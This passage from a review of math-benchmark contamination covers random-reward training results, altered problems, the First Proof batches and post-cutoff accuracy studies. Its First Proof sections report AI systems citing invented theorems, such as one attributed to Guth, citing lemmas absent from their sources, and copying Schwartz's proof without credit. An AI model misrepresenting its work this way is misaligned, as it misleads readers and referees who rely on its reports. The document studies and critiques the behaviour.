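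Post-training makes the exposure harder to detect. The post-trained version of Qwen3-14B exactly completed only 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 43.6% for the base version. This may only mean that post-training made the model less likely to continue whatever text it is given. The Qwen results also matter for the post-training experiment, which treated its starting models as clean. If Qwen2.5's training data already included GSM8K, the supposedly clean versions were contaminated too, and the measured gaps are too small.

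### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that the model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so Qwen's improvement must have come from something already in the model.

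Wu and colleagues think it was memory. To test this, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained the model on expressions with 5 or 10 steps. Because the answers are often long decimals, they gave partial credit for close answers. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, it improved slightly and erratically on 5-step problems, and the improvement mostly disappeared at 10 steps.

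This is suggestive, but long arithmetic is very different from contest mathematics, so the gains could have vanished for reasons other than the absence of leaked answers. The results from Wu and colleagues also suggest a simpler cause for much of the original improvement. On MATH-500, the untrained model scored 50.6% when they put the question in Qwen's official chat format and 72.2% when they gave it as plain text. That 21.6-point difference is almost exactly the gain from random rewards. As they point out, training largely brought the model back to its plain-text score. The model may mainly have learned to handle the chat format, whether or not memory had helped it reach 72.2%.

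Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorization inside the model. As training with wrong rewards went on, Qwen became more certain of the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text, questions included. Llama got worse at both. They traced the effect in Qwen to a few middle layers, and could strengthen or weaken it by scaling the activity of particular neurons there. But they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards, which would also include questions it got right because it had learned the format. They attribute a small improvement on LiveMathBench, which they treat as clean, to something like this.

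Other researchers have found gains from random rewards where recall is a less likely cause. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used random rewards to train a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned from a stronger model's outputs. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before the training became unstable and the score collapsed. A smaller Qwen model, which may also have been contaminated, did not show similar gains. They conclude that the gains depend on the model's strength. But they also report that both the original Llama and the stronger model show contamination on MATH-500, so this experiment can't rule out recall.

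Their explanation also has a gap, because it can explain why random rewards damage strong models less but not why those models improve. Suppose a model writes G answers to a question and n of them are right. With correct rewards, the right answers would together receive a credit of n(G − n)/G, and Chen and colleagues show that random rewards take away exactly this much on average. With 16 answers, that is 4 units if 8 are right and 1.75 if 14 are right, so a strong model loses less. But the loss is always the whole credit, so on average random rewards give right answers no advantage over wrong ones.

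The best evidence against a pure contamination account comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested OLMo 2 on newly generated word problems. It compared the 7-billion-parameter model at the end of the first stage of pretraining with the same model early in midtraining. Both versions trained on the same sampled answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had generated the answers, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7.

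In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs still raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. The best run makes the gain look larger than a typical run would, but training on random tokens can't have helped the model recall any particular answer. It could have brought out a way of answering that the model had learned from similar questions. *Mirage or Method?* adds that a 2025 comparison of models and tasks found gains for Llama too, but only on two kinds of logic puzzle.

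Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the Qwen gains unresolved, so improvement under random rewards is a poor measure of contamination. The completed questions are much better evidence. The dispute affects many studies, because 44 of the 46 in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

### Are altered problems simply harder?

An evaluator who can't retrain a model without the test problems in its training data can change the problems instead. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) describes a benchmark of 522 problems from the Putnam, a difficult contest for North American undergraduates. For 100 of the problems, a program can change the constants and the names of the variables. The paper reports that models' accuracy dropped sharply on the changed versions and attributes this to memorization.

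Another possible reason is that the changed problems are harder. Whether the problem about 2²⁴ gets harder depends on the change. The original answer is 7 because 24 has seven divisors greater than 1. Replacing 24 with 36 leaves the problem about as hard, since the same method gives 8. But if the question is about 2²⁴ − 1, counting the divisors of 24 no longer helps, and the solver has to factor 16,777,215 to find that it is not a perfect power, so the answer is 0.

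*MATH-Perturb* (2025) uses both kinds of change. Its simple versions keep the original method of solution, while its hard versions need a different, more difficult one. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that the hard versions are more complex. We would therefore expect even a model that had never seen the originals to score lower on them. A model that still answers 7 to the question about 2²⁴ − 1 gives stronger evidence of prior exposure, because greater difficulty doesn't explain that particular wrong answer.

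Separating difficulty from memory requires a similar model that has not seen the test. Suppose a clean model scores 60% on the original problems and 50% on the altered ones, while a contaminated model scores 64% and 50%. The contaminated model drops by 14 points, 10 due to difficulty and 4 to exposure. Kocyigit and Yildirim made this comparison with GSM8K and GSM-Plus. After supervised fine-tuning, exposure helped more on the original questions than on the altered ones, and the difference grew with model size. After reinforcement learning, the difference shrank with size and in some cases reversed, though four models are limited evidence for a trend.

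All the released models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Exposure to questions like these would add less to the score of a current model such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which already solves most of MathArena's final-answer questions.

### From contest problems to theorems

In the controlled experiments, the leaked text consisted of questions followed by their solutions, as in the test. A research paper seldom contains the question. In the models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained, rewording a question was enough to remove the whole benefit of exposure. If that were true of all models, source papers would hardly raise scores.

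Larger models can probably retain material that they see only once in training. Ye and colleagues found that OLMo 2 could often answer new questions about concepts that occurred only once in its training data. Post-training may also make a paper's results easier to recall, as it did with the GSM8K answers. Training a model on research-level questions might bring back results that it seemed to have forgotten, even if none of the questions came from the papers containing those results.

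The effect of model size is hard to predict, because a larger model memorizes more from each copy but also trains on far more other text. Of these experiments, the one with five copies is closest to the case of a typical paper, and it raised scores by a few points. However, those copies came late in training and had exactly the same form as the test. Qwen's knowledge of MATH-500 may be a better comparison for a famous theorem with hundreds of restatements.

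Proofs should be harder to reproduce from memory than final answers because they are longer. To have an even chance of reproducing a 10,000-token proof word for word at temperature 1, a model would need an average loss of about 0.00007 per token. The braided-grid bound, 3n − 2, is only a few tokens long. But a model can benefit from having seen a proof without reproducing it word for word. A capable model that has retained the idea of the double count can write the rest in different words. The small models in the experiments on length couldn't do this, so those experiments probably understate how much a proof in the training data can help.

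## How can familiarity with papers pass for understanding?

Someone who understands a theorem can say why it holds, what goes wrong without each assumption, and how to adapt the argument to a new case. A grader usually sees only a page of correct terms with a correct bound at the end. A model trained on the relevant papers can often produce that page without being able to explain or adapt the argument.

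### Four kinds of imitation

A model can answer a question correctly by restating a paper's abstract. Suppose someone asks why a braided grid with n rows has at most 3n − 2 crossings, and the model replies that one counts the crossings twice, once along rows and once along diagonals. The reply is correct, but it is a sentence from the paper's abstract. If the next question is whether the bound still holds for grids on a cylinder, the abstract doesn't contain the answer, which depends on how the diagonals are counted at the edges.

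A model can also guess an answer from the usual form of such results. If bounds on grids tend to look like an + b, two small cases are enough to find a and b. One row allows 1 crossing and two rows allow 4, so the guess for n rows is 3n − 2. Mathematicians guess like this too, but then they have to prove the guess.

In a transplanted proof, the model takes the proof of one theorem and replaces each object with its counterpart in another problem. A double count for braided grids might become a double count for braided cylinders, with little changed except the nouns. The new proof may be complete and correct, and its theorem may be new, so it is much harder to dismiss than a lucky guess.

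Finally, a model can cite a real paper for a claim that the paper doesn't contain. The models that Niimi tested sometimes made up whole references, but here only the theorem is invented. A proof looks finished when its key inequality "follows from Theorem 4" of a real article on grids, and the reader has to open the article to find out that Theorem 4 is about something else.

### Problems without published solutions

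First Proof is a series of tests that use problems mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed the first batch, ten questions from their own research, in *First Proof* (2026). Each question had a proof of roughly five pages or less. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released them on 13 February, after giving the public about a week to try the questions.

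The organizers said the answers had never appeared on the internet, in talks or anywhere else in public. They had tried about 20 candidate questions on commercial models and dropped any for which a model found an earlier answer they hadn't known about. This check can miss things, and they asked readers to report any contamination they had overlooked. The trial runs could themselves have leaked material, mainly the questions, since the organizers kept their own answers private. Google kept the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30, even with data sharing turned off, and either company could keep them longer in some cases.

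According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, AI systems together solved at least six of the ten problems. But some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it was often unclear how much people had helped. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems, people had chosen the best of a few attempts to submit. Readers can't tell from results like these what a model already knew, what it worked out, and what its users worked out.

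For the second batch, the organizers ran and graded everything themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how contributors submitted problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. From 23 to 30 April, the contributors tried their problems on versions of ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. They used zero data retention, meaning the provider kept no record of the exchange.

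One purpose of these trials was to exclude problems that a solver could answer from a nearby proof in the literature. The organizers discarded two problems, one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result and the other because a model's search found a reference from which the answer followed quickly. None of the models solved any of the remaining ten. The trials did not include ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was not available under zero retention but later took the test.

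Four systems took part. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times, divide up the work and check the results. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness both relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and technical faults disrupted its run.

Thirty specialists refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and each solution had at least two referees. The possible grades were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and rejection, and the first two counted as a pass. Revisions were minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to make them and wouldn't need to look again. Bad exposition or citations alone could not lower a correct solution's grade below minor revisions.

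| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA Moonshot | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | minor | reject | reject | reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 5. Stochastic equations | flawless | reject | reject | reject |
| 6. Lattices | no output | flawless | flawless | reject |
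| 7. Combinatorial topology | flawless | minor | flawless | minor |
| 8. Matroids | reject | major | reject | reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | major | reject | major | reject |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, and 17 of the 39 solutions passed. Because of the rule on citations, a pass means only that the mathematics was right or nearly so. To find out where the mathematics came from, one has to read the referees' reports.

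### Theorems that are not in the paper

On Problem 4, by Larry Guth of MIT, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro based its proof on an invented theorem. It cited the theorem as Proposition 9.1 of "Area-expanding embeddings of rectangles", a relevant paper by Guth himself that contains no such statement. The theorem was essentially the statement to be proved, so the proof was short.

ChatGPT's prompt may have encouraged this. The prompt, which OpenAI supplied, instructed the model to work very hard and not to return until it had a complete proof. Other systems sometimes reported that they had not solved a problem. ProofCouncil, for example, presented its result on Problem 4 as only partial, and the referees found real progress in it.

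On Problem 3, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT both combined a guess with false citations. They tried to prove an inequality for every probability up to 1/3, the range where specialists suspect it holds. Their proofs relied on two lemmas that do not seem to be in the sources they cited. The referees found a counterexample to the UCLA version of one lemma, and even a slightly weaker form of ChatGPT's version would have settled an open conjecture. Both systems thus had a plausible answer and an outline of a proof, but were missing a step that nobody else had proved either.

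The referees found a wrong, irrelevant or invented reference in at least 13 of the 39 solutions, and only three of those 13 passed. They also noticed that solutions tended to have meticulous detail on routine steps but little on the hardest one, sometimes just a remark about "standard arguments". On Problem 8, ProofCouncil cited two papers for a claim that is not in the literature. One paper proves a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

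### Problem 2 and the Möbius band

You can make a Möbius band by giving a strip of paper a half twist and gluing its ends together. If the strip is too short for its width, you can't do this without stretching the paper or pushing it through itself. Richard Schwartz of Brown University proved that a strip of width 1 must be longer than √3, about 1.73. His proof, published in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2025, settled a conjecture from 1977.

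For First Proof, Schwartz changed the problem so that the strip consists of flat triangles, and a map into space may distort each triangle as long as it shortens the edge on the strip's boundary and lengthens the other two. The task was to prove that √3 is still the limit. Schwartz's theorem doesn't apply, because it is about strips whose lengths don't change. Before the test, Schwartz wrote that a solver would have to either invent a new proof or recognize that the paper was relevant, understand its proofs and translate them. A good graduate student who knew the paper might do this fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years.

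One half of the solution shows that no strip shorter than √3 works. It finds two straight segments in the strip whose images in space are perpendicular, lie in one plane and do not cross, and then compares lengths. The other half constructs bands with lengths as close to √3 as one likes.

All three systems that solved the problem proved the first half using Schwartz's method. Parts of ProofCouncil's solution follow Schwartz's paper line by line, with its terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and even its labels T, B, D and H, but the solution never cites it. The UCLA solution uses the same four labels and cites two older authors on Möbius bands, but not Schwartz. ChatGPT cited the paper only as background for the second half, without acknowledging that the first half was based on it. One referee, evidently Schwartz, called the UCLA omission "pretty shocking". The organizers note that they would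 have flagged such a solution for plagiarism if a person had submitted it.

The labels are good evidence of borrowing, because another mathematician might independently think of looking for perpendicular segments but is unlikely to choose the same four letters. They don't show whether the systems remembered the paper or read it during the test, since the test computers could fetch papers from the web. ChatGPT's run on this problem used about 100,000 input tokens, though the prompt and question fill only a page or so. The extra tokens may have come from papers it read, or from its own drafts fed back as input. Whether the systems remembered the paper matters for deciding if the training data is to blame. It matters less for judging understanding, because copying an argument from memory shows no more understanding than copying it from the web.

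*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes First Proof as a test on "genuinely novel mathematics", and Nature reported that its problems did not appear in the training data. Both descriptions fit the ten problem statements, but a proof very close to the one needed for Problem 2 had been in print for at least five months. The preliminary trials didn't reveal this, probably because the models in them couldn't adapt the proof within half an hour. Such a trial rules out only the similar proofs that the trial models can adapt, and the stronger systems in the actual test could adapt more of them.

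Familiarity doesn't explain everything in these solutions, though. For the second half, ProofCouncil built a band from six triangles, a construction that surprised the referees. Momus openly relied on the paper but failed because it applied Schwartz's theorem as though it covered every band of this general type. That is almost the statement to be proved, and it ignores that the new maps change lengths. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness adapted the paper's proof correctly, though neither gave credit.

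### Problem 1 and the missing reference

The evidence of borrowing is weaker for Problem 1. The problem is to determine whether there is a mathematical structure in which each symmetry can be described effectively using some finite list of elements, but no single list works for all the symmetries. Such a structure exists, and the contributors had needed several days to find an example. One referee said that an expert who knew Turetsky's work and a later paper by Alvir, Turetsky and others could have solved the problem in a few hours.

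Three solutions passed. The referees criticized two of them, from the UCLA harness and ChatGPT, for not citing Turetsky's "Coding in the Automorphism Group of a Computably Categorical Structure" or any of the papers that use its technique. They thought the systems were reasonably likely to have known this work, since the problem shares keywords with the paper's title. They said that if a system did know the work, not mentioning it was a serious failure.

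Nothing in the published reports ties these solutions to Turetsky as closely as the four labels tie the others to Schwartz. The contributors' description, which they registered before the test, doesn't mention Turetsky. A system could have found the technique independently, as people often do, and the text of a proof alone may not show whether it did.

### New arguments on other problems

Problem 3 is about weighted coin flips. Some weights add up to 1, and each one counts with probability p, independently of the others. The problem is to find the values of p for which the chance that the counted weights add up to at least p is itself at least p, whatever the weights are. This fails for p = 0.4. With three weights of 1/3, at least two have to count to reach 0.4, and the chance of that is 35.2%, which is less than 40%.

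The contributors' main idea was to connect this question to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, an almost 40-year-old problem in combinatorics. A partial result on the conjecture shows that the inequality holds for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed this connection, even though its central criterion was, after a trivial rescaling, a case of the same conjecture. It still proved the inequality for p = 1/k and, by an argument the referees considered new, for p = 2/k with k at least 6. Unlike a system that imitates papers, ProofCouncil did original mathematics but missed literature that would have let it prove more.

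Problem 5 asks whether a randomly disturbed heat equation, with an extra push that acts only where the solution is exactly zero, has at most one long-run statistical equilibrium. The contributors used newer methods because, they wrote, the push is too irregular for classical ones. An earlier paper had also described one classical method as seemingly out of reach. ProofCouncil used a tool called the stochastic sewing lemma to prove an estimate for the irregular term, after which a classical argument worked. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless, and one of its intermediate results was stronger than the contributors' own. The ingredients were all known, but a model that relied on what had been written about the problem would have avoided this route.

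On Problem 9, which asks for a combinatorial description of certain coefficients, three systems found correct descriptions that differed from one another and from the human one. The referees considered ProofCouncil's the nicest. ChatGPT's proof, however, clearly used work by John Lentfer, one of the contributors, without citing it, so a solution can reach a new answer and still rely on someone else's method.

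Problem 7 may be the best test of comprehension in the batch, though it was also one of the easiest. The contributors had defined a new kind of geometric complex and asked whether it is always contractible, meaning it can be shrunk to a point. They wrote beforehand that the whole challenge was understanding the new definition. They had spent two or three hours trying to prove a related property before finding a counterexample. All four systems found counterexamples, even Momus, which solved nothing else. The systems can't have done this just by remembering theorems about the complex, because there were none.

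Poor citation doesn't reliably indicate imitation either. ProofCouncil's solutions to Problems 3, 5 and 9 all lacked references they needed, and the referees flagged citation problems in at least 11 of the 17 passing solutions. Cost is a slightly better clue. ProofCouncil spent $86 on Problem 2, where it had a proof to follow, compared with $712 on Problem 3 and $313 on Problem 5, although it spent only $36 on Problem 9.

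*ProofCouncil* (2026) compares its harness with a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro, the harness's main base model, on nine problems. It leaves out Problem 6, where errors on OpenAI's side kept the harness from producing any output. The harness solved 6 of the nine, and the single query solved 4. Because the harness relied mainly on that model, its extra successes, on Problems 3 and 5, probably came more from longer work and repeated checking than from papers in only one system's training data.

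### The third batch

First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third batch on 14 October. The ten new problems had unpublished proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and could give a wrong solution a negative score. A blank answer or an admitted partial result got zero for correctness, so bluffing could now score worse than either.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists the number of problems on which each system's average correctness score was at least 0.5:

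| System | Base model | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | mainly GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | (used alone) | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

The base models come from First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). At least one system solved each of the ten problems. Only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions had adequate citations, compared with 7 of ProofCouncil's. First Proof still found that the leading models cited the literature substantially better than before.

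So a model that leaves out a reference may be able to supply it when a harness makes it check. But ProofCouncil also called other models and cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone, and *From Solvers to Research* warns that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra and did worse than the model on its own. The 7 and 9 shouldn't be compared directly with the June results either, because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

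Better attribution also doesn't mean less borrowing. If the UCLA harness had cited Schwartz in its first paragraph, its proof would have been more honest but no more original. The attribution score is useful because when a solution names its source, a reader can compare the two and see which steps are new.

Automatic grading would lose this information. Even a perfect logical check would have passed the UCLA proof about Möbius bands without flagging any link to Schwartz. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that their harness, Ansatz, completed nine problems in each of the second and third batches, as judged by a verifier that was also a model. They distinguish such results from expert validation.

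### Proving false theorems

A model that only imitates the look of a proof should also be able to "prove" false theorems. BrokenArXiv, a test on the MathArena platform, asks models to do this. Its makers originally took theorems from papers and altered them to make them false. For instance, they might have changed the braided-grid theorem to "at most 3n − 3 crossings".

Altering a theorem, like altering a contest problem, can itself make the question easier or harder. The false bound above fails for a single row, where it allows no crossings but the true maximum is 1. A model could reject the bound by checking this case, even if it had learned nothing about the proof. If the original theorem was in its training data, it could also reject the altered statement because it differs from the memorized one, and contamination would then look like good judgment.

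In August 2026, the test switched to claims that new papers refute. Such a claim may have been a reasonable conjecture for years, and earlier papers may have given evidence for it or proved special cases. A model that relies on those papers would tend to treat the claim as true, so it is harder to score well through familiarity alone unless the refutation was in the training data.

Each response gets a score from 0 to 3. A model that always abstains earns 66.7%, so an abstention must be worth 2 points. This makes the percentages look better than they are, since a score of 70% is barely better than abstaining on every question. A model that tries to answer can easily score lower than one that always abstains.

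Of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses in the August edition, none claimed a proof, 77 called the statement false, and 91 said the model could not prove it. If every verdict of "false" earned full marks, the model's score would be about 82%, 15 points more than if it had abstained throughout.

It is impressive that none of the 168 responses claimed a proof. If the responses were independent, a model that bluffed more than about 1.8% of the time would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no bluffs. The evidence would be weaker if several responses were to the same statement. Still, GPT-6 Astra looks much more careful here than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did in June, when it made up a theorem and attributed it to Guth, though ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had been instructed not to stop without a complete proof.

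However, the model's 91 admissions don't show whether it understood what was wrong with the claim. A model that had tried and failed to prove a true theorem could also have given any of them. They do show that it could tell a finished proof from an unfinished one, which is valuable to anyone who has to read its output.

The 77 verdicts could show understanding, depending on the reasons behind them. A correct counterexample would be strong evidence, because the model must have worked with the definitions to find or check it. A bare verdict would be weak evidence, because every statement in the test is false and a model could be right every time by calling them all false. GPT-6 Astra evidently didn't do this, since it abstained on more than half. But it might still have rejected some claims because they looked too strong, as some true theorems do. Adding recently proved conjectures of similar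 difficulty to the test would show how often the model rejects true statements.

### Is adapting a proof a form of understanding?

Mathematicians often adapt known proofs, and nobody would conclude from this that they don't understand their own proofs. The human solution to Problem 10 adapts an argument about groups to von Neumann algebras, which are algebras of operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. One of its two authors had published the original argument with a colleague in 2024. The human solution to Problem 3 extends an older argument by Alon and others.

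In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recalls the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing. His own trick is to replace a manifold, a space that looks flat close up, with a related object from ergodic theory. The trick and two papers that use it appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considers as far apart as they could be. Seeing that a tool fits an unexpected problem can be most of the work of solving it. Sauer doesn't treat the reuse as copying, and calls the solutions "deeply creative".

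Even when the source is obvious, the adaptation can fail. Not every argument about groups carries over to von Neumann algebras. On Problem 10, ProofCouncil and ChatGPT had a workable overall strategy but did not establish the technical steps it needed. On Problem 2, a solver had to find each place where Schwartz's proof relied on paper keeping its lengths, and replace that step with one that needed only the new rules. Momus didn't do this and made no progress. The other three systems did, and they probably could not have done so without some understanding of what each step was for.

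However, one can check that each line of a proof still holds in a new setting without seeing why anyone would have thought to write it. The crucial idea in the Möbius proof is to look for the two perpendicular segments. Schwartz had worked on the original problem on and off for about four years, and any system that had the paper got that idea from it, along with the order of the steps and the assurance that they led to a proof. A student who handed in such a solution would have shown that they could read a difficult paper, but not necessarily that they understood why the answer is √3.

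The poor explanations in many of the solutions are ambiguous evidence for this view. On Problem 6, ChatGPT gave a correct proof using the same general strategy as the contributors' unpublished one. A referee described ChatGPT's proof as having "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". The contributors considered their argument rather novel, with little related literature, so a model can apparently write an unilluminating proof without having copied it. Published human proofs often leave out the motivation too.

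In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum taken from the mathematician Terence Tao. At one end, a model reproduces a solution that was in its training data. Towards the other end, it combines known results and techniques in ways that can amount to legitimate research. The solutions to Problem 2 fall in between. ProofCouncil's six-triangle band is closer to research than the first half of its solution.

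Both sides have a point because they mean different things by "understanding". The three successful systems understood Schwartz's proof well enough to adapt it to new rules, which a mathematician with a similar problem would find useful. They did not show that they could have found the proof themselves. Problem 2 is therefore a fair test of whether a model can derive new results with known methods, but the 2025 paper contaminates it as a test of whether a model can invent the method.

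A better test of the first ability would pair problems like 2 and 10. A published proof would work for one problem with modest changes, but one step would fail for the other, even though it looks equally promising. A system that understood the proof should stop at that step and say what is missing, while one that was only replacing the nouns in it would probably continue to the end.

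## Do models do worse on papers newer than their training data?

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, but they usually know roughly when it ends. A model can't recall a paper written after that date, so evaluators can compare its accuracy on papers from before and after the cutoff. Lower accuracy on the newer papers, known as post-cutoff decay, suggests that recall raised the score on the older ones. Researchers who ran this test on theorems from arXiv mostly found no decay, and one group has since changed how it interprets that result.

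### How a drop could reveal recall

In the simple model of inflation, s is 0 for papers after the cutoff and the score is just a, so the score should drop by the whole inflation, sq(1 − a). If a model has seen all the older papers, recalls 5% of the answers and would otherwise get 40% right, it should score 43% on the older papers and 40% on the newer ones. This assumes that a is the same for both groups, meaning that their questions are equally hard for a model that recalls nothing.

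Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, treated the September 2021 training cutoff of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo as a natural experiment. They tested the models on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and Project Euler, a set of mathematical puzzles usually solved by writing a program, and counted how often each problem appeared in public code on GitHub. The models did better on pre-cutoff problems that appeared more often, even after adjusting for difficulty, but this link disappeared for later problems. This is better evidence of contamination than a drop in scores alone, because harder new problems would not by themselves explain why the link disappeared.

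*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) used a simpler version of the test on programming tasks in four languages. On tasks from after GPT-4o's training cutoff, the model's success rate was 19.2 points lower in Java, at 32.8%, and 14.2 points lower in Scala, at 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, it was about equally low on older and newer tasks. The study suggests contamination as the explanation, since the training data probably contains much less OCaml and Haskell. But the newer tasks could also have been harder in all four languages, because a success rate that is already low can't fall much further.

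### Theorems as questions

*RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025) applies the test to research mathematics. A language model reads the LaTeX source of arXiv papers, picks out theorems with one exact answer and turns each into a question. For example, one theorem is that a Peisert graph, a network built from a finite field with q elements, has q(q − 1)(q − 5)/48 triangles. The question describes the graph and asks for the number of triangles in terms of q.

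The pipeline extracted 14,747 theorems from 4,000 papers posted between May and September 2022. It classified only 407 as having a single exact answer, and 280 questions remained after it discarded trivial ones. It rejects inequalities because a weaker bound would also be true. For example, it would reject "A braided grid has at most 3n − 2 crossings" but accept "the maximum number of crossings is 3n − 2".

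The final mathematics set in *RealMath* has 633 questions, from papers of mid-2022 and of December 2024 to March 2025. Three models had training cutoffs between these periods: GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three did better on questions from the newer papers. *RealMath* suggests that the models had trained on a lot of mathematics from shortly before their cutoffs and were more familiar with current topics. It considers easier mathematics an unlikely explanation.

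Another of the study's results could be a sign of recall. The models normally received the paper's text up to the theorem along with the question. On questions from computer-science papers, o4-mini got 42.3% right with this text and 21.6% without it. The study concludes that models can often infer what the notation means. But one question that models could answer without the text asks for the limit of a ratio α(f)/ρ(f) and defines none of the three symbols. A model that gets this right has either guessed the definitions or seen them before. The computer-science papers all appeared before o4-mini's cutoff, so it could have recalled some of them. Asking such questions about papers from after the cutoff would help distinguish inference from recall.

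### One dataset, two readings

A different group then repeated the test over a longer period and on more models. It started with 20,277 arXiv papers in mathematics and physics, posted over the 26 months from May 2023 to June 2025. Following the *RealMath* method, o4-mini wrote questions that take more than five steps to solve, and GPT-4.1 removed trivial ones and duplicates. People checked the rest and rejected 47, which left 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers, 856 of them in mathematics, spread roughly evenly over the months. Eight models answered the questions without web access, two each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Meta.

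On average, accuracy rose by 2.19 percentage points after the cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 3.78. The group published this in September 2025 as *Beyond Memorization*, which concluded that questions requiring several steps of reasoning resist contamination. The paper advised benchmark makers to aim for depth of reasoning rather than keep collecting new contest problems.

The group had dropped that conclusion by July 2026, when the work appeared at a conference as *Test of Time*. Zhang, Dev and colleagues now say explicitly that the lack of a drop in performance on newer papers does not rule out contamination. They think rewriting a theorem as a question may change it so much that the model no longer connects it with the paper, in which case the test would not detect that the model had seen the paper in training.

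The overall average also combines two subjects with different results. In physics, all eight models scored higher on papers from after the cutoff, by 3.6 points on average. In mathematics, six scored higher and two scored lower, Llama 3.3 by 5.2 points and o3-mini by 3.5. The average change in mathematics is +0.8 points. Applying the study's method for all sixteen results to these eight gives an interval from about −2.0 to +3.6, so the mathematics results are consistent with a small rise, no change or a small drop.

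### Blanks in the abstract

To test the new explanation, Zhang, Dev and colleagues made cloze questions from the abstracts of the same papers. They blanked out five meaningful terms in each abstract and had another model judge the answers. One abstract begins by describing a framework for "local stability for [blank] processes", where the missing word is probably "stochastic".

They first did this with the *RealMath* papers and the three models from that study. On papers from after the cutoff, accuracy was 3.8 points lower for GPT-4o mini, 5.3 for Llama 3.1 and 3.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If recall explains the whole drop, the inflation formula implies that the models recalled between 5% and 9% of the blanks in the older abstracts.

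On 400 papers from the newer dataset, the losses were smaller. This table compares them with the same models' results on transformed questions, as changes in percentage points after the cutoff:

| Model | Transformed, mathematics | Transformed, physics | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +1.6 | +3.7 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.5 | +5.1 | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +4.1 | +2.5 | −1.5 |

Cloze scores were consistently lower on the newer papers, but each drop was small. Five blanks in each of 400 abstracts give 2,000 answers, so the difference between the two halves of the sample has a margin of error of at least 4 points. Llama 4 Scout gained half a point under one of the study's alternative scoring rules, which measures overlap in wording.

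Recall of the particular abstract also can't matter much here. The model o4-mini correctly filled in 49.0% of the blanks in abstracts from after its cutoff, compared with 49.7% in earlier ones. It evidently fills in most of the blanks from a general knowledge of mathematical English.

That knowledge also goes out of date. If a new term became common in 2024, a model with a 2023 cutoff would miss it in every later abstract, whether or not it had memorized any earlier ones. This could help explain why the losses were larger for the *RealMath* papers, since more than two years separate the older group from the newer one. The newer dataset has no gap around each model's cutoff, so vocabulary had less time to change. But recall could produce the same pattern, because papers from 2022 had more time to accumulate citations and copies.

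Rewording alone may not explain the contrast between the two kinds of question. *RealMath* gave its models the paper's text verbatim up to the theorem, which should have helped them recognize the paper, yet accuracy didn't fall on newer papers. A simpler explanation is that a theorem's exact answer is harder to retain than the terms in an abstract, which listing pages and citing papers repeat.

### The same check on programming problems

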